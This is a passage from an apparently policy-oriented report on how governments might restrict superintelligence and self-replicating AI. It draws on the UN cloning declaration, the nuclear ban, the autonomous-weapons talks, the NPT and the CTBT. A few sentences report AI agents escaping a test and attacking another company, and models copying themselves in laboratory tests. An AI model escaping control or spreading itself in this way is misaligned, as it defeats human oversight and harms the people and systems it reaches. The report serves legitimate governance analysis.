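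The channel would be less useful for preventing superintelligence, because an alert comes after an incident, and a government would need to know about a training run before it started.

### What other states could withhold

States without frontier companies still control some things that those companies need. These levers differ in how many governments have to act together.

| Lever | Who holds it | How many must act | What a universal body could add |
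|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Mainly the Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Two or three | Political support |
| Chip manufacture | Mainly Taiwan and South Korea | One or two | Very little, since Taiwan is not a UN member |
| Market access | The European Union and other large markets | A handful | One standard for all markets |
| Data centre sites and electricity | Any state with power, land and good connections | Nearly all | A common licence that no state undercuts |

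Chipmaking equipment is the strongest of these sources of leverage. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms supply other essential tools and materials. The Dutch government and a few others could in theory make new chips conditional on inspections without a vote in the General Assembly. This would take effect slowly, however, because chips already installed would keep working for years. The Netherlands also lacks full control over ASML's exports, since the machines contain American components and the US government has long pressed it to restrict sales to China. It could therefore impose such conditions much more easily with US support than over US opposition.

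Chip manufacture poses a problem specific to the UN. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Taiwan has no seat in the Assembly because the UN recognises the government in Beijing as China's only representative. A treaty negotiated among UN members would depend on factories whose government could not sign it. China would resist any wording that treated Taiwan as a state. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan among the questions the September meeting left unresolved. A small coalition could deal with Taiwanese companies by contract or through parallel national laws. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons, so it would take a great risk by restricting American access to chips.

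Restricting market access is a more flexible form of pressure. If the European Union banned models from companies that refused inspection, it could lift the ban as soon as they complied. Companies would find it harder to give up several large markets than one. The UN could help by providing a common test for compliance.

Universal membership would matter most for data centre sites. OpenAI announced projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates in 2025, and both governments later signed the September call. Either could make a permit or a power connection conditional on outside inspection. A company that disliked the condition could build in a neighbouring country, so each host has a reason to set weak conditions. A licence that all UN members used would remove that reason. It still could not stop frontier development, because even if every other country refused to host American companies,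 the United States would keep the 75% of computing power it has at home.

Measures that need only a few states could pressure the developer states to accept a limit, at considerable risk to the states that used them. Measures that need nearly every state would work better after the United States and China had agreed to a limit, because they would keep companies from moving to places where it did not apply.

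The United States could retaliate against a state that threatened its chip supplies by cutting off access to American models, which Europe briefly lost in June. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to US tariffs, and a year later the United States was still negotiating for supplies to return to appropriate levels. This is good evidence that control of an input can influence a developer state, but China could withstand retaliation far better than the Netherlands or Norway could.

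Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest that mid-sized economies should reduce their dependence by pooling computing power, energy, researchers and data to build frontier models. Distributed training, in which data centres in several countries work on the same model, has made this more practical, though nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models. Unlike access to someone else's model, joint development would give the partners a say in how developers train and test at least one family of frontier models.

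The plan would make a ban on superintelligence harder to negotiate, because it would add a third group of governments with frontier projects to protect, and a treaty would need their consent too. The technique that makes the plan possible would also make cheating easier, because inspectors looking for one enormous data centre could miss a training run spread across ten smaller ones.

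## Bans pursued by General Assembly majorities

Since 2001, UN members have used the General Assembly to pursue bans on human cloning, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. In each case, some of the countries that had or were developing the technology opposed the ban or tried to narrow it. The cloning campaign ended in a non-binding declaration, and the nuclear campaign produced a treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined. The campaign against autonomous weapons had produced no treaty by December 2026.

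### Human cloning, 2001 to 2005

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means cloning a person to produce a baby. Four years earlier, Scottish scientists had announced the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, Dolly the sheep, and by 2001 a few private groups said they would soon clone a human. On 12 December 2001 the Assembly set up a committee, open to every member state, to consider a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, the committee first had to work out a mandate for the negotiations, including a list of the legal issues to cover. It met for a week in early 2002.

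Nearly every government wanted to ban cloning to produce a baby, but they disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo for its stem cells and never implant it in a womb. Both kinds of cloning begin when a scientist removes the nucleus from an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell and prompts the egg to develop. The resulting embryo could become a baby only if it were implanted in a womb.

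The United States and more than 60 allies wanted a treaty against both reproductive and research cloning, Baptist Press reported. Many of them believed that an embryo is a human life and that creating one to destroy it is therefore wrong. They also argued that once laboratories hold cloned embryos, nobody can reliably stop someone from implanting one. Britain, Belgium, China and others answered that research cloning might lead to treatments and that governments could license it safely.

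Belgium proposed a compromise under which all parties would ban reproductive cloning and each could decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. Supporters of the full ban rejected this because a treaty that left research cloning to national choice would seem to approve of it. For those who gave embryos full moral status, banning only reproductive cloning was even worse, because no one would be allowed to implant a cloned embryo and every one that scientists made would have to die.

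In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee decided, by 80 votes to 79 with 15 abstentions, to put the question off for two years. Iran had proposed the delay on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, with support from Belgium and India, according to the United Nations. The full Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but by the end of 2004 both sides had given up on a treaty and agreed to work on a declaration instead.

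The committee approved the declaration in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, so its supporters were a minority of those taking part. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) records that the full Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 states were absent, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*. Fewer than half of the UN's 191 members at the time had voted for the text. Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it, although they had started the process together.

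The key sentence of the UN declaration on human cloning calls on governments to ban all forms of cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). A government can read "inasmuch as" to mean "because", which condemns all cloning, or "to the extent that", which may allow any cloning the government considers compatible with human dignity. The British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, complained of "an ambiguous declaration" that might cause confusion about research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. Many Islamic countries abstained, reportedly because governments had not agreed on whether embryo research was legitimate medicine.

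The declaration had little visible effect on countries able to clone embryos. Britain, which had licensed its first research cloning project in 2004, kept its licensing system. The United States had pushed hardest for a full ban, but Congress has never outlawed either kind of cloning, and in 2013 scientists in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos.

Nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. National laws and the danger to mother and child probably explain this better than the declaration does. The failure to agree on a treaty therefore did less harm than it might have. It mattered most in countries with no law on cloning, where a clinic could have opened freely.

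Nearly all governments supported a ban on reproductive cloning, but many would accept it only as part of a wider ban that also covered cloning for research. The narrow treaty would have left the dispute over research open, and supporters of the full ban could have kept campaigning for it. They held out instead, so there was no binding worldwide ban on either kind of cloning.

### The nuclear ban treaty

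Sponsors of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, by contrast, went ahead without the countries that had the weapons. Austria, Mexico, South Africa and other governments had grown impatient with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the main nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. They had also spent several years drawing attention to what a nuclear explosion does to people, including at conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014.

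In October 2016 the General Assembly's First Committee voted by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to open negotiations on a legally binding ban on nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour. The full Assembly confirmed the mandate in December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

The negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons used the General Assembly's rules, so two thirds of the states voting could adopt a text and no single government could block it. They finished after about four weeks of meetings in March, June and July 2017. None of the nine nuclear-armed states, including North Korea, took part. On 7 July the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

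The treaty bans developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A party may not help anyone else do these things or let another country station nuclear weapons on its territory. The treaty leaves open which body would verify the disarmament of a nuclear-armed state that joined.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed 50 ratifications to enter into force, and none had to come from a nuclear-armed state. It took effect on 22 January 2021 and now has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report. Together, they make up more than half of the world's countries. Two of the parties, South Africa and Kazakhstan, once had nuclear weapons on their soil but had got rid of them by the mid-1990s.

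The parties held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports, and agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Because nuclear-armed states did not take part, the parties could reach consensus on a text much more critical than those states would have signed.

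### Stigma and the arsenals

Supporters of the nuclear ban did not expect the nuclear-armed states to join soon. They argue that a treaty can change the behaviour of governments that reject it by making the weapons shameful. Once most of the world has declared a weapon illegal, banks become reluctant to finance its makers, and parliaments in allied countries question more closely whether to host it. The governments that keep it then face growing political pressure.

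The treaty against anti-personnel mines is the usual precedent. A group of states negotiated it outside the UN in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. The United States never joined, but it almost stopped using such mines, and the international trade in them nearly disappeared. This is fairly good evidence that stigma can affect countries outside a treaty. But stigma has limits. Five European countries that border Russia have since left the treaty, and the United States agreed in 2024 to supply mines to Ukraine. Mines are also much less important to a major power than its nuclear deterrent.

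In October 2016, before anyone had drafted the nuclear ban treaty, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper warning that a ban could damage the alliance's nuclear planning and urging them to vote against negotiations. Governments rarely lobby this hard against a text they think will have no effect. The lobbying worked on most of the allies. Sweden, then outside NATO, voted to adopt the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it, and joined the alliance in 2024.

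Supporters most often cite divestment as evidence of the treaty's effect. The Dutch pension fund ABP, one of the largest in the world, said in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. The Netherlands had voted against the treaty six months earlier, so stigma had spread to a country that had refused to join. It is harder to show that the treaty caused ABP's decision, because Norway's state fund had begun excluding such companies more than ten years before the treaty existed, and ABP dropped tobacco companies at the same time.

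Divestment also does little to limit the weapons themselves. Missile makers work under contract to governments, which pay from taxes and can pay more if capital becomes more expensive. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many European investors have relaxed their rules on arms companies in general.

Legal pressure is also likely to be weakest on the governments the ban was written for. A widely supported treaty can contribute to customary law, which in principle binds every state, but a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming is normally exempt from it. The United States, Britain and France objected on the day the conference adopted the text, saying that they would never join and would not accept that the treaty contributed to customary law.

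No nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon because of the treaty. The world's total has fallen since 2017, from roughly 15,000 warheads to a little over 12,000, but mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. China's arsenal has more than doubled. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile in March 2021, two months after the treaty took effect. The president of the Assembly told the Review Conference that he expected the global stockpile to grow, and the parties expressed alarm at the modernisation of arsenals and the increasing reliance on deterrence.

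Supporters can fairly reply that five years is a short time to judge a treaty meant to change attitudes, and that a war in Europe would have raised demand for nuclear weapons regardless of the law. Both points are true, but they mean the argument from stigma has no clear test. Supporters have not said by what date stigma should have reduced an arsenal, or by how much.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bars the 75 countries that have joined it from hosting other countries' nuclear weapons. This is a practical commitment now that Russia has stationed some of its weapons in Belarus.

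### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms through separate protocols. Its 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus.

CCW members have agreed to a ban of this kind before. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. All three of those powers later joined the protocol. But no major power thought it needed blinding lasers, whereas several now regard autonomous weapons as essential.

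Because progress was slow, supporters of a treaty turned to the Assembly. In 2023 Secretary-General Guterres called on states to adopt a legally binding instrument by 2026 (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023). Later that year the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Its main message was the "urgent need" for the international community to address the concerns these weapons raise (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2023).

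The later resolutions asked for more. The one of 2024 set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). That mattered because about a third of the UN's members are outside the CCW. In 2025 the Assembly called on the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations", as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) put it. The votes, with those in favour first, then those against and the abstentions, were:

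| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In October 2026 the committee approved a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour.

Belarus, North Korea and Russia cast the three votes against the resolution in 2024. Fifteen states abstained, including China, India, Iran, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) noted that many of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI. The United States voted in favour that year, but this did not commit it to accepting a treaty, since the resolution only arranged more talks.

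None of the resolutions of 2023 to 2025 opened negotiations, although over 160 states supported them and 113 had been enough to launch the nuclear ban talks. Most governments preferred to keep working through the CCW because the main military powers belong to it. This approach seemed to be producing results in September 2026, when an expert group of the CCW's 128 parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

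### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference open negotiations. In a video message, Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

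*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda, but a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

The text then became weaker almost every time it appeared on the screen:

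- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" stood beside "negotiate" as an alternative, and "instrument or instruments" beside "protocol". A further sentence suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law.
- On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- Overnight this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
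- At about two on Saturday morning the draft still said "negotiate" and still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both.
- By half past three both had gone.

The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding or prohibit anything. Guterres missed his 2026 target, even if it was only to start negotiations by then, as one passage of the report suggests.

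Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, although most of the specific objections in his account came from Russia. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Because decisions required consensus, the majority kept making concessions to a government that may have been unable to accept any of them.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively. The strongest argument for it is that Russia and the United States remain in a process with an end date and an agreed definition to work from. A text they helped to write would be more likely to bind them than one they had boycotted. But either country can use the consensus rule again at every later stage, while armies continue to acquire the weapons. Activists say drones that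 can strike on their own are already in use in a few conflicts.

The majority can still go back to the Assembly and ask for a negotiating mandate, as the sponsors of the nuclear ban did. It would then have to decide whether a treaty without the main military powers is worth having.

### Applying the cases to superintelligence

Governments that all want people to stay in control of AI could divide over superintelligence as they did over cloned embryos. A narrow treaty would forbid releasing superintelligent AI before its developer can control it, which is close to a principle OpenAI has already published, while a broad treaty would forbid building it at all, as the Statement on Superintelligence demands. A company trains a model the same way whether it means to keep it in the laboratory or release it to the public.

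Supporters of the broad ban would have a stronger practical argument than supporters of a broad cloning ban had in 2003. A ban on release alone would not stop AI systems from escaping, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out of a test and attacked another company, whereas a cloned embryo in a dish cannot implant itself. But campaigners who hold out for the broad ban run the same risk as in the cloning debate, which is ending up with a declaration so ambiguous that every government can claim to comply. They might do better to accept a narrow treaty if it also required developers to report large training runs, since inspectors would need those reports under a broad ban too.

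Cloning is also too encouraging a comparison. Scientists and companies did the work, as they do in AI, and governments could regulate them with ordinary laws. But a cloned baby would not have given any country military or economic power. Breaching a cloning ban once would also have been a limited wrong, whereas a single breach of a superintelligence ban might cause the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

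The nuclear ban shows that states without a technology can write a binding treaty against it within a year of the mandate. A majority could do the same for superintelligence, and could set terms that let the treaty enter into force without the United States or China. The treaty would not bind those two countries, so its value would depend on the stigma it created.

Stigma might work better against AI companies than it has against nuclear weapons, because governments own nuclear weapons while private companies build most frontier AI. A missile maker's main customer is a government that wants the missiles. AI developers raise money from investors in many countries, sell to the public and compete for a small number of researchers who can choose where they work. Parties to a treaty could forbid their banks, pension funds and chip suppliers from dealing with any company trying to build superintelligence.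 This would put direct pressure on the company even if its government had not changed policy.

There are good reasons to doubt this would be enough. The company's home government could replace lost investment with public money or defence contracts, especially if it thought a rival was close behind. People also like and use AI products, and it would be hard to shame a company for researching a stronger version of something its critics use at work. The movement against nuclear weapons could draw on the testimony of people such as Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima at 13 and spoke at the Review Conference. No one has lived through a superintelligence disaster, so campaigners can only describe what they expect.

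This route is also much too slow if some forecasts are right. The nuclear ban took just over four years from the Assembly's mandate to entry into force, and its effect on attitudes is still disputed almost six years later. Bengio said in July 2026 that some people at AI companies expected AI to be designing its own successors within two years.

The comparison fails most clearly because nuclear weapons already existed. By 2017 nine states had arsenals, and their defence plans and those of their allies depended on them. Nobody has superintelligence, so a ban would require governments to forgo something new, which is usually easier than giving up something they already have. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a small example. Timing also matters far more for a ban on superintelligence, because states might be unable to shut down a superintelligent system that had escaped control, whereas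 a nuclear-armed state that changes its mind in 2050 can still dismantle its warheads.

If supporters of a superintelligence ban insisted on negotiating with both developer states under a consensus rule, they would probably meet the kind of resistance seen in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The US government already rejects any central control over AI, so its delegates would probably weaken each draft or stop the talks from starting. The states that resisted in Geneva were protecting weapons that their own armed forces want, and some of those states were at war. Frontier AI is a little different because the heads of several leading companies have publicly asked for a slower pace, so a government that refused a limit would be acting partly against the advice of its own industry. This advantage would disappear if armed forces came to depend on the most advanced models.

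### Applying them to autonomous replication

Most governments could accept a narrow ban on deliberately releasing AI that spreads itself. Wider bans, on building models that can copy themselves or on publishing their weights, would divide governments much as research cloning did. A treaty could follow Belgium's 2003 compromise on cloning. Every party would outlaw deliberate release and agree to remove copies from its networks, and each could decide for itself whether to restrict open-weight models.

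Campaigners who consider open weights the main danger would then face the same choice that the United States faced over cloning. They could object that a treaty that leaves publication to national choice seems to approve of it. They could also object, correctly, that anyone who has downloaded a capable model can later release it. But rejecting the treaty on those grounds would leave the world without an agreed duty to clean up, and would not remove any published models.

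Like nuclear weapons and unlike superintelligence, autonomous AI replication already partly exists, since some models can copy themselves in laboratory tests. States can count and destroy warheads but cannot recall published model weights, so a treaty on replication would have to concentrate on conduct and defence.

A treaty among willing states would also achieve more against AI replication than the nuclear ban can against warheads. The 75 parties to the nuclear ban cannot dismantle another country's weapons. If 75 countries agreed to find and remove self-spreading AI on their own networks, copies would have fewer places to run. Stigma would add less than it does against nuclear weapons, because most governments already treat releasing malicious software as a crime, and those whose intelligence agencies use such software do so in secret.

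The talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent for limits on military use. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons needed 12 years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, even though such weapons were already appearing on battlefields. They might agree on a definition of replication faster, since a computer either copies itself or does not. Russia and the United States would probably resist a rule that covered their cyber forces, as they resisted limits on autonomous weapons. Sponsors could exempt armed forces to win the two governments' support, but the rule would then not cover some of the organisations best able to build a self-copying AI and most likely to have a use for one.

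## Nuclear treaties that needed the major powers

No country with nuclear weapons took part in the 2017 nuclear ban, but the main nuclear powers helped negotiate two older treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits which countries may have nuclear weapons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. The great majority of countries have joined both. The NPT took effect within two years, but the CTBT is still not in force after 30, mainly because of a clause specifying which countries had to ratify it first.

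### From the Irish resolution to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began with a small country, Ireland, whose foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed resolutions on the spread of nuclear weapons in the General Assembly in 1959, 1960 and 1961. Irish diplomats concentrated on the United States because only Washington could overcome the doubts of its NATO allies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, and they won American support only after John F. Kennedy became president. The 1961 resolution called for a pact between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The Assembly then passed the matter to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired.

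The talks were held up for several years because the United States was considering a joint NATO nuclear force that would have given West Germany a role, and the Soviet Union opposed it. After the United States dropped the plan in 1965, both governments began to submit drafts. *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025) describes how they largely settled the two central articles between themselves, though the United States had to bargain with its allies at the same time. Article I forbids nuclear-armed parties to transfer nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids the other parties to receive or make them. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts, which left the article on inspections blank and had no article on disarmament.

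Other governments then won several changes, which the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) traces through declassified American documents:

- Mexico, which took the lead for the non-aligned countries, was the first to propose a separate article on disarmament. It became Article VI.
- Italy and West Germany wanted a time limit. The United States had wanted a permanent treaty but accepted 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent in 1995.
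- Western European countries already had an inspection agency of their own, Euratom. They won the right to deal as a group with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections.

The superpowers made these concessions to get other countries to join. In December 1967 a Soviet diplomat told American officials that the non-nuclear countries were ganging up on both superpowers, and that they had only a month or two left to reach agreement.

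On 12 June 1968 the UN General Assembly commended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and asked for it to be opened for signature. France, Argentina and Brazil abstained. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, after Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other states had ratified it. The United States and the Soviet Union deposited their ratifications on the same day, so neither had to go first.

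The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, but the drafters did not make its entry into force depend on them. Both stayed out until 1992. If all five nuclear powers had been required to join before the treaty took effect, it might not have done so until after the Cold War.

### What the NPT offered, and the complaint about it

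Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to get them and to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear material. They received two things in return, according to the treaty text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Article VI requires every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

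These promises are uneven. A non-nuclear state had to start talks on inspections within 180 days and bring an agreement into force within 18 months after that, but Article VI has no deadline. The nuclear-weapon states can also veto any amendment, so the others cannot add a deadline without their consent. Italian officials complained in 1968 of "second-class status", and Brazilian officials saw the treaty as an affront to their sovereignty.

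The world's stockpile has fallen from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, which the nuclear powers can cite in their defence. Their critics answer that the cuts came mostly from deals between Washington and Moscow, that all the nuclear powers are modernising their weapons, and that nobody has begun talks on eliminating them. The critics' complaint has a good legal basis, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that Article VI obliges states to conclude such negotiations as well as to pursue them.

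Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) disputes the usual view that the Non-Proliferation Treaty rests equally on non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful technology. It argues that this view is diplomatically convenient but hides a conflict between the fear that more countries will get the bomb and the fear that the superpowers will race each other. A government that cares mainly about stopping the spread of the bomb can call the treaty a success without any disarmament.

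The parties meet every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. A sentence about Iran was a major obstacle, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In 2022 Russia objected to wording on a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and in 2015 the United States blocked the text over a conference on the Middle East. The main obstacle each time was a regional dispute, so these failures have less to do with the broken promise on disarmament than critics sometimes suggest. They do show how easily an outside dispute can block agreement when a meeting this large requires consensus.

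The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have slowed the spread of the bomb. US intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build one. Five countries have built their first bomb since 1968 (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), and South Africa later gave its weapons up. The political scientist Etel Solingen gives the treaty some credit but thinks domestic politics may have mattered more. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Members can withdraw on only three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A State Department analyst had feared much the same in 1968, when he warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then leave.

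A similar exit clause would be dangerous in an AI treaty. A state could legally gather chips and engineers for permitted work, give notice, and start a prohibited training run three months later. Drafters could require a much longer notice period or continued monitoring of the chips after a state leaves.

Nobody has superintelligence, so every state could make the same promise not to build it, and the treaty would not need two formal classes of member. It might still create two classes in practice, because a limit set just above today's best models would let American and Chinese companies keep selling those models while everyone else bought them. The governments that asked for training and computing power at the Geneva Dialogue might accept that arrangement in exchange for access, as non-nuclear states accepted their status in exchange for nuclear technology. After more than 50 years of Article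 VI, they would be wise to ask how much access they would get and by when.

### The test ban and its 44 required states

The test ban is a closer model for a ban on superintelligence because it treats all its parties alike. A 1963 treaty had already banned its parties from testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but it allowed them to continue underground. Talks on a complete ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a negotiating body that decides by consensus. In December 1995 the General Assembly called for a finished treaty within a year. When work resumed in January 1996, the draft still contained about 1,200 brackets around disputed text, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks.

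India refused to let the Conference adopt the final text. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament, and it objected to a clause that prevented the treaty from entering into force unless India ratified it. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes that the Conference usually adopted the treaties it negotiated. India's refusal could therefore have blocked the treaty.

Australia took the treaty to the General Assembly instead. It attached the unchanged Geneva text to a letter to the Secretary-General and introduced a resolution with 126 sponsors to adopt it (United Nations' *General Assembly Would Adopt Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996)). IPS reported that the Australian ambassador called this "merely procedural". On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and 5 abstentions.

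The move worked because nearly every country, including all five recognised nuclear powers, already accepted the text. The Assembly overcame one country's veto on adoption, but it could not change the clause on entry into force without reopening negotiations on the whole treaty.

That clause, Article XIV, requires ratification by 44 named states. According to Reaching Critical Will, these are the members of the Conference that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, and the treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies. Russia, China, Britain and Pakistan had insisted on a strict condition, according to the Acronym Institute. Its main purpose was to require ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan, the three countries then close to having a nuclear arsenal or thought to have one already. A list based on reactors included them without singling them out, but it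 also gave a veto to countries such as Colombia and Bangladesh, which had no weapons programme.

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that is preparing for it to take effect. The 179 did not include nine of the 44 states that must ratify before it can do so: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996) shows that seven of those nine voted for the text, including Pakistan, which has never signed it. A government's vote in the Assembly is therefore a poor guide to whether it will ratify.

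Several of the nine are waiting for each other to ratify. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. China has held off ratifying since, and Pakistan has generally tied its decision to India's. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. The NPT had a similar problem in 1968, when Pakistan would not sign without India, and Argentina and Chile would not sign without Brazil. But none of those countries could stop the NPT from taking effect for everyone else.

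A long list of required ratifications is risky even without such rivalries. If each of 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 10% (0.95⁴⁴). With two states, it would be about 90%. Each added state is another possible veto, though these figures are not forecasts because governments watch each other's decisions.

Patricia Lewis, who ran the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote in her foreword to Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) that states burdened the treaty with these provisions because they believed it could only be agreed that way. She may be right that a looser clause would have lost Russia or China in 1996. The drafters could still have added a way around the list, such as letting the states that had ratified waive it after some years. Article XIV provides only for conferences that decide by consensus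 how to speed up ratification. The fourteenth took place in September 2025.

### What the test ban achieved anyway

States have tested nuclear weapons on only ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and only North Korea has done so this century.

The monitoring system is also operating, although the treaty has not entered into force. The CTBTO has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year, and more than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are running. They detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. Member states receive the data within hours of a suspected explosion. When North Korea carried out its small first test in 2006, the network was only 60%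 complete, but 20 stations detected it. The network has since detected every test North Korea has declared.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, so its organization cannot yet send inspectors. This became a serious problem in 2026, when the United States accused China of conducting a very small test in June 2020. China denies the accusation. The available seismic data are inconclusive, and nobody can settle the question without access to the site, according to Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis", but his administration took no active steps to do so in 2026, Kimball told a Russian forum in September on behalf of the Arms Control Association. Funding is also under strain, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges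 nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

It is hard to say how much of the restraint the treaty caused. The five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by July 1996, two months before they could sign it. The United States had carried out more than half of the world's nuclear explosions and could rely on its data and computers instead of further tests. But France and China rushed through a final series of tests in 1995 and 1996, during the talks, which suggests that they expected the treaty to bind them in practice. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, although neither has signed.

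An AI treaty could also have a preparatory organisation. Signatories could pay for evaluators, shared definitions and a register of chips while they waited for ratifications. Remote monitoring would work less well for AI than for nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, but a training run only gives off heat and uses electricity, as any large data centre does. Inspectors would need to go inside to learn what the chips were doing, and the test ban's signatories have had to do without such access.

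### Broad membership or deep obligations

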